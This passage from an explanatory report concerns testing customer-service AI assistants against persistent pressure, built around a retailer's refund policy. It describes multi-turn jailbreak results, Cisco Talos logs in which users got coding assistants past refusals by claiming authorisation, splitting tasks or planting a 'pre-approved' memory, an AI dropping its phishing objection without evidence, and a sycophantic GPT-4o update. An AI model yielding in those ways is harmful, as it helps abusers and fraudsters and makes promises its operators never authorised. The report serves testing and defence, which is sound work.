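Some differences between models still exceed the margin after this correction. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is 13.5 points above Claude Opus 4.5's, and the margin for that difference is about 11 points even in the extreme case. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is just over three points, which is within the margin even if the attacks are independent. The five Claude models range from 11% to 16%, too close together for a buyer to rank them confidently.

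The attack success rate also doesn't show how many conversations included at least one successful attack. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to about 115 successful attacks, which could have occurred in as few as about 24 of its 97 conversations (a quarter) or been spread over all of them. For the retailer, the share of conversations with at least one success is more useful than the attack rate, because a customer needs only one improper promise.

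The researchers also do not describe how reliable the labels are. They took each success or failure from Cisco's existing test records without judging the replies again, and they give no figures for agreement between judges. Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed how much results can depend on how replies are judged.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the results because it sells an AI security product, AI Defense. In its summary, Cisco mentions the product and argues that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model. Cisco also observes that the widest gaps tend to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, but five companies are too few to establish a pattern. The commercial interest does not make the measurements wrong, but a replication with matched prompts by someone who does not sell AI security would be stronger evidence.

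A retailer can still use the study to rule models out. Gemini 3 Pro's 73% is too far above most of the other models' results to be sampling error. Cisco tested bare models on deliberately hard prompts, but a retailer considering Gemini 3 Pro would still need strong evidence that its own instructions and filters make up the difference. The study is much less useful for choosing among the models that did well.

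### Newer models, different yardsticks

Cisco's May study does not include the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The research organisation FAR.AI tested all four in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Cisco also runs a public leaderboard of model security, which it says it will extend as new models appear. Shvartsman explains in *Cisco LLM Security Leaderboard* that Cisco tests models in their base configuration, without extra guardrails, and combines single-turn and multi-turn results. Anthropic held eight of the top ten places when The Deep View published *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*.

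A combined score can mislead a company that cares mainly about how a model responds to persistent pressure. Averaging the two rates in the May study gives 14% for GPT-5.4 and 21% for Nova 2 Lite, which makes GPT-5.4 look safer. But in multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.4 gave way three times as often as Nova 2 Lite. The retailer should therefore check the multi-turn result for the exact version and mode it plans to use.

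FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across requests) for either model for less than an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

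The security company F5 found a similar order for the best and worst models. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Between them, a model's rank depends more on the test. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put GPT-5.4 in fourth place, just ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5, although a quarter of Cisco's multi-turn attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.4.

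None of these rankings measures whether an assistant will keep to a refund policy. Strong protection against dangerous requests doesn't guarantee firmness on ordinary ones, since a provider may spend much more on preventing help with weapons than on preventing concessions to a stubborn customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, ended up asserting a false fact in most of Tang and colleagues' factual conversations, though it is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol and their results are not directly comparable.

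### Testing the products people use

Unlike Cisco's test, a test of a live product includes the provider's instructions and filters. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Character.AI. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, testers posing as teenagers steered conversations towards violent attacks in 18 scenarios, among them school shootings, bombings and assassinations. The prompts contained clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks or language from misogynist online forums.

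The security association ASIS reports that eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of responses. These rates apply only to the investigators' scenarios, but they show that any safeguards the companies had put around their models often failed in the finished products.

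Reporters at Futurism ran a smaller test of whether assistants would give advice to stalkers. Grok described specific stalking tactics and recommended spyware apps, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts and in some cases encouraged the user to seek mental healthcare. A few prompts can show that a product will give a particular kind of answer, which is sometimes enough for a company to make a change, but they can't establish a failure rate.

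### A question that a victim or a stalker might ask

Stalking was in the news again in October 2026, when Digital Trends published Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (2026), with a headline warning that such prompts could help stalkers spy on victims. The article appears to be based on Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues' *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), which tested the same four chatbots. That study mainly examined the quality of advice for victims, so the title of NYU Tandon's announcement, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, describes it better than the headline.

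The researchers collected 193 questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research, all about abuse by a partner using phones, accounts, trackers and similar technology. They flagged 54 as "potentially adversarial" because the person asking seemed to want to carry out abuse, leaving 139 ordinary questions. One of the flagged questions was whether any spyware worked properly on recent iPhones. Each chatbot got one message per question and gave one reply, so the researchers did not test repeated pressure or arguments against a refusal.

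To get careful answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Prakash and colleagues put a statement that the user was a victim of partner abuse before every question, including the one about iPhone spyware. The statement may have unintentionally made the models more likely to answer, but the researchers did not run the flagged questions without it.

All four chatbots gave some answers that could help an abuser. Two of them, Ruth and Aimee, are made specifically for people facing partner abuse, and they answered two-thirds of the flagged questions. The researchers checked only 49 answers from each of these two products by hand, and just six of those 49 questions were flagged, so "two-thirds" apparently means four out of six. These products can fail in this way, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

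The evidence on ordinary questions is much stronger. Experts found some fault with 86% of the 268 answers they assessed. They rated answers unsafe in 54% of cases for GPT-4o and 74% for Aimee, usually because a necessary warning was missing. For example, a chatbot might explain how to remove spyware without mentioning that an abuser who loses access may become more dangerous. A filter for forbidden content would not catch this omission, because every sentence in the answer can be harmless.

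Users did not reliably notice these faults. The researchers asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate the advice. On average, they had the most confidence in Aimee's answers and found them the easiest to follow, although the experts had judged Aimee the least safe. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that the experts considered perfect and the rest, but only 22 answers were perfect. A retailer that relied on satisfaction scores could also miss faults, since a customer who has just been promised an improper refund is likely to be satisfied.

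Ruth and Aimee also show why testing the underlying model is not enough. Ruth uses Claude and Aimee uses GPT, but their developers have adapted the models in ways they do not fully disclose, so only a test of the finished products could show whether the adaptation helped. Overall, the two products did no better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the researchers' safety-focused prompt. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline was already recommending Ruth when they were tested. Newer models may well give better advice, so the rates are out of date for a company choosing a model now.

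The right response to a question about tracking someone can depend on who is asking, although designers of forbidden-request benchmarks normally assume that each prompt has one right response. A parent and an abusive partner may ask how to install the same monitoring app, and a victim may need to know how tracking works to stop it. The chatbot cannot tell which of them is asking, and refusing everyone would leave victims without help.

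### What attackers typed

Most tests use attacks that researchers have designed or collected. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, instead described prompts that people had actually typed. They came from logs left behind on computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The logs covered malicious software, fraud and break-ins, along with some work that appeared legitimate.

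Talos found that most of the time users only had to claim they were allowed to do the work. They said they owned the target, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws. Others split a harmful project across several sessions and files so that each request looked innocent on its own. Talos found no elaborate encoding or technical tricks in the prompts.

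One case resembles the retailer's problem. An operator wanted to message millions of people about an update to their account with a website called Tubely. The AI objected that people on the mailing lists had not signed up for the site, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former Tubely users. The lists' names pointed to other companies, but the AI reversed its view without any evidence and supplied an innocent explanation for the names.

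If the claim had been true, the AI would have been right to change its answer. So Pulipaka and colleagues' distinction between pressure and new information is hard to apply when the assistant cannot check what it is told. A customer who writes "your manager approved this refund yesterday" is giving relevant new information that may be false. The forged records in Uchibeke's bank experiment worked similarly.

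In another case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The AI built it, and began to resist only when signs appeared that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It then refused repeatedly, but the user already had the basic tool. A test that scored only the final reply would miss this failure.

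Testing one model in one conversation cannot detect some methods of getting around safeguards. A fraud operator stored an instruction in an AI's long-term memory stating that all targets were "pre-approved", and it carried over to every new session. Another user, after repeated refusals, switched to a model without safeguards and finished the work there. A benchmark would count the refusals as successes for the model that refused, although they did not prevent the harm. The retailer is less exposed to this kind of switching, because another company's chatbot cannot promise refunds on its behalf.

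Failure rates can't be calculated from the logs, because Cisco Talos does not report how many requests the models refused or how many users gave up, and people who stopped after a first refusal may have left little for investigators to find. The tools were coding assistants, which handle legitimate security work every day, so it is more reasonable for them to accept a claim of permission than it would be for a shop's chatbot. Talos is part of Cisco, so its findings are not independent support for the company's benchmark, even though the evidence is of a very different kind.

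Refusals sometimes worked as intended. In one set of sessions, the AI would not attack a production website without written authorisation and declined to build a fake form for collecting passwords. Elsewhere in the same user's logs, it tried to break in after a short claim such as "it's my own site". If a deployer tested only the first two requests, the safeguards would look dependable.

In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the Cisco researcher Biasini advised companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." But stricter refusals alone would also block some legitimate work. One user in the logs appeared to be a genuine security researcher, with a file listing the systems a client had authorised for testing, and the AI helped document more than 40 findings. The retailer faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because some customers who mention a manager's approval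 really have it. The assistant needs a way to check that approval, or a member of staff to refer the question to, so that its answer does not depend on how convincing the customer is.

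## How the shipped configuration departs from the intended protection

The retailer's managers care most that the assistant never promises a refund outside policy. No part of the assistant can run that rule directly, so a prompt writer has to turn it into instructions for the model, and an engineer has to turn it into filter settings. Someone else, perhaps trying to save money, chooses the model and the mode it runs in. Customers talk to the *shipped configuration*, meaning the model version, settings, system prompt and filters that are actually running. It can fall short of what the managers meant even if nobody made an obvious mistake.

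### From policy sentence to system prompt

Suppose the prompt writer puts "Only issue refunds in line with our 30-day policy". The retailer's assistant can't issue refunds, so this instruction, though it looks faithful, forbids something impossible and leaves out the promises the managers were worried about. A second attempt, "If a customer asks for an exception to the refund policy, decline politely", covers promises only when a customer asks for an exception. If a customer instead asks "When will the money for my coat arrive?", the assistant can still promise a refund by answering "Within five working days".

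Better wording helps, but the model still receives the rule as text among other text, and no separate program checks the finished reply against it. Information can leak as a result, as the security company Quarkslab found when it tested a client's customer-support assistant in a pre-production environment. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports that the assistant refused every direct question about itself, and the testers' first 129 attempts failed. A different kind of request then got the assistant to reveal much of what it had withheld, including its internal structure, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff, though none of the more than 200 attempts revealed the system prompt.

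El Yadini says that a rule in the system prompt checks the question, not the answer. This is slightly oversimplified, since the model also has the rule in its input while it produces the reply. Still, in all 129 failed attempts the tester asked the assistant to say something about itself, and a tester who stopped after 100 refusals would have reported that the assistant was robust. The rule seems to have worked much better at stopping those requests than at keeping internal material out of replies.

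El Yadini calls filtering the output the only reliable fix, but operators can also protect the staff procedures by keeping documents that customers must not see out of the assistant's reach. This doesn't work for promises, because an assistant that can tell one customer "your refund is on its way" can tell any customer the same thing. The case can't show how common the problem is, because it concerns only one client. Quarkslab did not know which model that client used, and the published demonstration runs on a simpler replica built around GPT-4.1-mini.

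### What the filters check by default

Cloud hosts differ in whether their filters are on by default, so the retailer may be wrong to assume that they will catch whatever its system prompt misses. Microsoft switches on its standard categories for every text model. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the models' "inherent safety" in *Safety settings*. On Amazon's Bedrock, the deployer has to include a filter, called a guardrail, in its calls to the model, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains. Any part of the retailer's software that leaves the guardrail out runs without it, however carefully it was configured.

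| | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Amazon (Bedrock) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, jailbreaks, protected text and code | No guardrail until the deployer adds one | Only fixed protections against core harms, such as danger to children |
| Default threshold | Medium severity for the first four categories | The deployer chooses | Off for the adjustable filters |
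| Messages checked | Not stated with the defaults | All messages, unless the deployer tags parts of them | Not stated with the defaults |
| Refund promises | Not covered | Not covered unless the deployer defines the topic | Not covered |

On Bedrock, the retailer can describe a forbidden topic in its own words. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives the limit as 200 characters in the Classic tier and 1,000 in the Standard tier. The managers' sentence fits easily into 200 characters, but its exceptions for faulty goods, lost parcels and a manager's written approval may not.

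A longer description would not solve the main difficulty, because a topic filter checks wording and the refund rule depends on facts. "You'll have your money by Friday" is correct for a coat bought last week and forbidden for one bought 45 days ago. Since the wording is the same in both cases, the filter would either block legitimate refunds or let improper promises through. The retailer needs its own check that looks up the order.

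That check also has to run on the assistant's replies. Amazon used to apply its guardrail policies to both inputs and outputs automatically, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes an option that lets deployers choose which to check. A retailer that checked only inputs to save money would screen the customer's complaint but not the promise the assistant made in reply.

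The names of the levels can mislead too. In Microsoft's system, "Low" is the strictest threshold because it flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only high-severity content. Yet Microsoft's overview labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". Amazon uses the same words for the amount of filtering, so "High" is its strongest level, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. An engineer who moved the assistant from Amazon to Microsoft and kept the filters on "High" would go from the strongest level to the weakest.

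Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists Off as the default for newer models, but its instructions for one method of sending requests still mark medium as the default. Amazon's filters can be on without blocking anything, because the "Detect (no action)" option only reports what they find.

If the retailer builds its assistant on Microsoft's platform as an *agent*, a system that can use tools such as an order database, it can give the agent its own guardrail. Microsoft warns that this guardrail fully overrides the one on the underlying model, so one team could cancel the effect of another team's model filter by adding a guardrail to the agent. The platform also doesn't check messages between the agent and its tools unless the deployer adds checks at those points.

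If the retailer sells in English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Polish, its guardrail may not cover every language. Amazon's Classic tier supports only the first three, and AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in languages they do not support. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), a repost of Amazon's announcement, says Classic was the default when Amazon introduced the two tiers. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in eight languages, including all of the retailer's except Polish.

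### The latest message or the whole conversation

Under sustained pressure, a filter's threshold may matter less than how much of the conversation it checks. A customer can spend nine messages building a case and then write "Great, please confirm that". An input filter that receives only the tenth message is unlikely to block it, because nothing in it is objectionable.

By default, a Bedrock guardrail used through Amazon's Converse interface checks every message in the request. But if the deployer tags any part of the messages for checking, most of the guardrail's filters skip everything untagged. AWS suggests using tags to check only the latest message, and Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an option that does this to improve speed and cut costs. In InvokeModel, another Bedrock interface, the filter for jailbreaks and similar attacks doesn't run unless the deployer tags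 the customer's text. A developer who moves from either interface to the other and keeps the same tagging habits could therefore lose protection.

Software between the assistant and the filter can also determine which text the filter checks. Google sells a separate filter called Model Armor, which companies often reach through a gateway, a program that routes requests to models. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a gateway that by default sends only the last chat message for checking. By default, agentgateway sends the system prompt, the message text and the results of tool calls. Two retailers with the same Model Armor settings could therefore have quite different protection.

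Checking the whole conversation history has another drawback besides cost. If a customer swears at the assistant in the second message, the filter may block every later message too, until the software removes that message from the history.

The retailer can find out what its filter checks with a simple test. It writes a phrase that the filter reliably blocks into the history of a test conversation, as an earlier customer message, and then sends a harmless follow-up. If the follow-up passes, the filter is probably ignoring the history. Bedrock can also report how many characters a guardrail checked. In one of AWS's examples the figure is 39 out of 72, because the rest of the message had no tag. (The same report can contain personal data that the guardrail masked in the reply, so it shouldn't go into ordinary logs.)

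### One switch that halved the failures

The choice of model and mode can weaken the rule even when the system prompt stays the same. Cisco's comparison of 15 entries included xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a difference far too large to be sampling error. The single-prompt rate also fell, from 34.15% to 23.98%.

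Buyers had little chance of learning about this effect beforehand. It did not appear in any public benchmark or model card that the researchers reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The article also describes the non-reasoning mode as the default.

A retailer could easily launch an assistant in a configuration it never tested. The team tests the assistant with reasoning on and is satisfied. Shortly before launch, someone switches reasoning off because replies take too long. The system prompt and filters stay the same, and nobody thinks of the change as a safety issue, so nobody repeats the tests.

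The result concerns one model, and others may react differently. Tang and colleagues found that models often gave way while their written reasoning still contained the right answer, so more reasoning won't necessarily produce firmer replies. Even with reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the study. Cisco tested bare models, so a good system prompt and filters could narrow the gap in a finished assistant.

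Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that "the base model sets the floor on what any production system can achieve". The second claim is probably right for open-ended conversation, where no filter can anticipate everything, but it is less convincing for refunds. If the retailer's software checked the order and replaced any refund promise that the order did not support, the assistant could keep to policy more reliably than its model would alone.

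Conley and Chang want providers to document how settings such as temperature (which controls how much the wording varies), guardrail tiers and reasoning modes affect safety. Until providers do, deployers have to find out by testing.

Modes designed only for protection also need testing. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point found pop-up windows could escape these restrictions and expose sensitive data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2026.

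### Changes after launch

A configuration that matched the policy at launch can stop matching it when the provider updates the model, even if the retailer changes nothing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

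*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. None of the evaluations it used to make that decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI later traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

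A retailer that judged new model versions by customer satisfaction could repeat this mistake. Many providers let deployers request a dated model version instead of always getting the newest one. A dated version prevents such surprises until the provider retires it.

Filters also change, and the deployer often has less control over when. Amazon periodically updates the models behind its guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, these updates apply automatically, and customers should keep testing their guardrails. Google Cloud doesn't change the configurable filters for a Gemini model after releasing it, but may change them for the next model. A retailer that upgrades to a new Gemini model may therefore get a new filter at the same time, and if behaviour changes, it won't immediately know which change caused it.

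Model Armor has numbered versions, which makes changes easier to follow, but a deployer that chooses "Stable" gets whichever version Google currently considers stable. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) records that version 3 became the Stable version in most regions on 18 September 2026, and configurations set to Stable moved to it automatically. Google is retiring versions 1 and 2, so deployers who had fixed their configuration at either one have until 17 December to move in most regions.

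These updates may well be improvements, but a deployer can't always tell. In early 2026, a customer posting as jaehyung1.lee on Microsoft's support forum reported that Azure's filter had started giving lower severity ratings to content it had previously blocked. The customer suggested three explanations: the filter had become more accurate, it had become less sensitive, or the change was temporary. The customer also asked whether Microsoft kept a history of filter changes that customers could review. This single report doesn't establish what happened inside the filter. But a deployer who had kept labelled examples from before the change could at least have checked whether the filter was now missing harmful content or had stopped blocking harmless content.

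### Why nobody can check every combination

Testing every configuration means judging a very large number of replies. If the retailer is considering 3 models, 2 reasoning modes, 4 filter levels, 5 versions of the system prompt and 6 languages, it has 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720 configurations to test. With 100 test conversations of ten replies each, a person or an automated grader has to judge 720,000 replies. Choosing whether the filter checks the latest message or the whole conversation doubles that total. If the provider then updates one of the three models, a third of the results are out of date.

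The retailer could instead start from one configuration and change one setting at a time, which requires testing only 16 configurations. But this method assumes that each setting has the same effect whatever the others are. If the retailer compares filter levels only in English, it won't discover that the filter does nothing in Polish. Similarly, comparing languages only with reasoning on won't reveal that a model gives in to pressure in Polish only when reasoning is off.

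Software testers often compromise by testing every pair of options together at least once. In this example, the minimum is 30 well-chosen configurations, because prompts and languages alone form 30 pairs. These tests catch a filter that fails in Polish if they include something it should block. They can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, such as one prompt in Polish with reasoning off.

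Tests like these are useful while a retailer is still choosing its settings. After launch, most of the 720 configurations don't matter because no customer will use them. A retailer that settles on one model, mode, filter level and prompt runs only six configurations, one for each language. It can test those thoroughly if it knows which ones they are.

### Recording what actually runs

To know that, the retailer needs a versioned record of the whole configuration. Recording only the model's name is not enough, because several of the gaps described above would not change it.

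| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and whether its name can later point to a newer one |
| Runtime settings | Reasoning mode, temperature and maximum reply length |
| System prompt | The full text in every language |
| Filters | Version, categories, thresholds, whether each filter blocks or only reports, and which text it receives |
| Documents and tools | The version of the refund policy and the list of tools the assistant can use |
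| Conversation history | How many earlier messages the software resends and what it cuts |

Every change, however small, gets a new version number and date, and the software attaches the number to each conversation it logs. When a customer complains about a promise made in March, the retailer can look up which version was running at the time.

The record should list the settings read from the running system. If an engineer copies them from the design document instead, the record won't show where the product differs from the plan. If a vendor's filter has no visible version number, the retailer can at least note the date and keep that day's test results.

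It also helps to start the record with the managers' sentence and list beneath it the prompt line, the filter or order check, and the tests meant to enforce it. If nobody can name a filter or check for "never promise a refund outside policy", the managers learn that their rule depends entirely on the model following an instruction.

### Testing the intended and shipped versions side by side

A record can show that two configurations differ, but not whether the difference matters to customers. To find out, the retailer runs the same test conversations on the version the managers approved and on the live one, with the same judge and in the same week. Tests of the live version should take the same route as customers' messages, because messages sent straight to the model may bypass the gateway that decides what the filter checks. The test conversations should also include legitimate refund requests,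 to catch a version that refuses too much.

Suppose a retailer tests the approved and live versions of its assistant on the same 200 scripted conversations, in which a customer pushes for an improper refund. The approved version agrees to the refund in 6 conversations and the live version in 15. Both agree in 3 of the same conversations, which don't help distinguish the versions. That leaves 3 in which only the approved version agrees and 12 in which only the live one does. If the two versions were equally likely to agree, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so the live version is probably worse. The retailer can then restore the approved settings one at a time, repeating the tests after each change, to find which one is responsible. If restoring any single setting makes no difference, it may have to restore them in combination.

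With fixed scripts, the customer's later messages may no longer fit once the two versions have replied differently. A simulated user that adapts avoids this, but the versions then face different arguments, so the retailer needs more conversations to be confident of a difference. It makes sense to use fixed scripts to find a faulty setting and the adaptive user to check that the repaired assistant withstands pressure.

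Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the success rate for any of the most effective techniques or content types rises by more than three percentage points. They chose three because the widest margin of error for any model's overall single-prompt rate was 2.11 points. However, the difference between two rates with that margin has a margin of about three points, and each technique accounts for only some of the 2,006 prompts. Chance alone could therefore trigger a review fairly often. That may be acceptable if a review takes an hour, but not if it delays every release by a week.

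Two versions can also perform equally badly, so the retailer needs an absolute limit on improper promises as well as a comparison. It should also repeat the tests at regular intervals, even when its own record hasn't changed. If the results get clearly worse while the test set, the judge and the record stay the same, the provider, the host or a filter vendor has most likely changed something, and the retailer can show them the dated results when it asks what happened.

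## How to audit an assistant for persistence

Comparing the approved and live versions of an assistant only helps if the test conversations are hard enough. If the customer in every script gives up after one refusal, both versions will probably pass. An audit for persistence uses scripts in which the customer keeps asking, and runs enough conversations to estimate how often and when the assistant gives in.

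### Turn each rule into a statement that a test can contradict

The rule "Never promise a refund outside policy" is too vague to test. The retailer could instead write: "If the order is more than 30 days old and its record shows no exception approved by a manager, the assistant must not say or imply that the customer will get their money back." A tester can then check the order date, the record and the reply.

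A second statement could cover false claims about actions taken: "The assistant does not say that staff have the request unless the software has sent it to them." A third should cover customers who are entitled to a refund.

Microsoft's open-source tool ASSERT can help with the drafting. *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how it turns a written policy into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which staff can edit. The tool then generates test conversations from the list and scores the results against it. In the worked example, a travel-planning assistant tested on five scenarios had a policy violation rate of 60% and an excessive refusal rate of 40%. A single combined score would have hidden that the assistant was both breaking the policy and refusing too often.

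Microsoft warns that vague specifications produce vague scenarios, so the retailer should settle borderline cases before it generates any tests.

### Test the product that customers use

As in the comparison of versions, the test messages should go through the retailer's own chat service. Some audit tools don't work this way by default. In Petri, which Anthropic developed, an auditor model normally writes the system prompt and invents the tools the tested model can use. This setup is useful for studying a model, but it leaves out most of what the retailer has built.

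Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs audits inside real products, but only in three coding assistants: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. ASSERT can test any application that a Python function can call, including one behind a web address, according to the *Callable Target* page of its documentation. The retailer's engineer would write a short function that passes each test message to the chat service and returns the reply. If the engineer also records the assistant's internal steps, the judge can check whether the assistant looked up the order before answering.

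The retailer also needs test orders whose dates move with the calendar. An order set up as 25 days old will fall outside the refund period a week later, and a correct refusal would then look like a failure.

### Choose the customers' goals and how hard they push

Each scenario combines a customer request with a way of insisting on it. Six requests might be improper, such as a refund on a coat bought 45 days ago, on a worn coat or on someone else's order, and four might be legitimate, such as a refund on a coat bought 25 days ago.

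*Jagged Judges*, which examines how firmly models hold to a verdict, offers a useful design for the levels of insistence. *Jagged Judges* (2026) applies four types of pressure for ten turns each, then mixes them in random order, and finally uses a persuader that reads the whole conversation and adapts. A version for the retailer might look like this:

| Level | What the customer does after a refusal |
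|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the request in different words |
| 2 | Describes hardship or gets angry, but adds no relevant facts |
| 3 | Makes a claim that needs checking, such as "your manager agreed to this" |
| 4 | Mixes the first three levels in random order |
| 5 | Reads the whole conversation and tries whatever seems most likely to work |

The levels make the results easier to act on. If the assistant fails mainly at level 3, it probably needs a way to verify approvals, which a firmer tone in the system prompt won't provide.

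Because replies vary, each scenario needs several runs. With ten runs each, testing the six improper goals at five levels takes 300 conversations, and the four legitimate goals add another 200. At up to ten replies per conversation, the judge may have to label up to 5,000 replies.

### Use simulated customers and human testers

Open-source tools can run most of these conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a general framework for testing models. Petri is built on Inspect, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Microsoft offers PyRIT and ASSERT.

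| Tool | What it automates |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs a set of test cases through a model or agent, over many turns if needed, and scores the results |
| Petri | An auditor model plays the user and a judge model scores the conversation |
| Petri Bloom | Generates and runs repeatable tests of one chosen behaviour |
| ASSERT | Drafts behaviours and test cases from a written policy, runs them and scores the results |
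| PyRIT | Sends attack prompts in many forms, runs multi-turn attacks and scores the replies |

Petri comes with more than 170 scenario descriptions and 38 scoring dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. These cover general concerns such as sycophancy, so the retailer would have to write its own for refunds. Meridian Labs' *Custom Tasks* shows how to package a customer-service audit with its own scenarios, scoring rules and reference material. Meridian Labs recommends Bloom over the standard Petri audit for repeatedly measuring a single behaviour, such as improper promises.

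By default, Petri lets the auditor rewind the conversation when the assistant resists and try something else, which a real customer can't do. This can distort a persistence test because each rewind is an extra attempt, so the retailer should either switch rewinding off or count every rewind.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a recognition researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make scenarios more realistic for this reason, and the customer-service example scores each conversation for realism and evaluation awareness. Testing through the real chat service removes some of the clues, but a simulated customer who writes in flawless paragraphs can still reveal the test.

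Human testers are worth including because they may try things a simulated customer doesn't, such as the forged records in Uchibeke's contest. The retailer's support staff already know how its customers argue, so a few of them could spend an afternoon trying to get the assistant to make an improper promise. The overall failure rate should exclude their results, because they will concentrate on whatever seems to be working. Each successful attempt should become a new scenario for the simulated customer to repeat.

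### Record when the first failure happens

A judge should label every reply, not just the last one. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) scored each turn from a transcript cut off at that point, so that later messages could not influence the label. Under pressure, one of Google's Flash-Lite models broke its constraints in 42% of runs at the first turn, 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. A final score alone would have hidden that most of the increase came after a single follow-up message. There were only 38 runs for each model and type of prompt, but the method suits any audit.

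Conversations differ in length because some simulated customers give up and the assistant passes others to staff. This complicates the count, since an assistant that made no improper promise in a two-message conversation might have made one if the conversation had lasted ten messages.

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, handles conversations of different lengths by counting each one only for as long as it lasted. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied it to 84,540 runs of an artificial task in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The model took the small reward at the first step in about 6% of runs, and had taken it by the last step in roughly 17%. The first-step failures happened before the model had waited at all,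 so a total failure rate can overstate the effect of persistence.

Suppose the retailer's 300 improper-refund conversations turn out as follows:

| Replies | Conversations still running | First improper promise | Ended without one | Risk in this period | Share with no promise so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 300 | 6 | 24 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 3–4 | 270 | 27 | 33 | 10.0% | 88.2% |
| 5–6 | 210 | 14 | 46 | 6.7% | 82.3% |
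| 7–8 | 150 | 6 | 44 | 4.0% | 79.0% |
| 9–10 | 100 | 3 | 97 | 3.0% | 76.7% |

The risk in each period is the number of first promises divided by the number of conversations still running. To get the last column, multiply the shares that survived each period so far. After four replies, for example, the figure is 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. (For simplicity, the table assumes that customers who left did so at the end of a period.)

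An estimated 23% of customers would receive an improper promise by the tenth reply if they all stayed that long. Dividing the 56 promises by all 300 conversations gives only 19%, because some customers left early. The lower figure is also useful because it describes the assistant with its handovers to staff.

The 23% is based on the assumption that the customers who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. If the assistant hands its most persistent customers to staff, those who remain are easier to refuse, and the true figure for ten replies would be higher.

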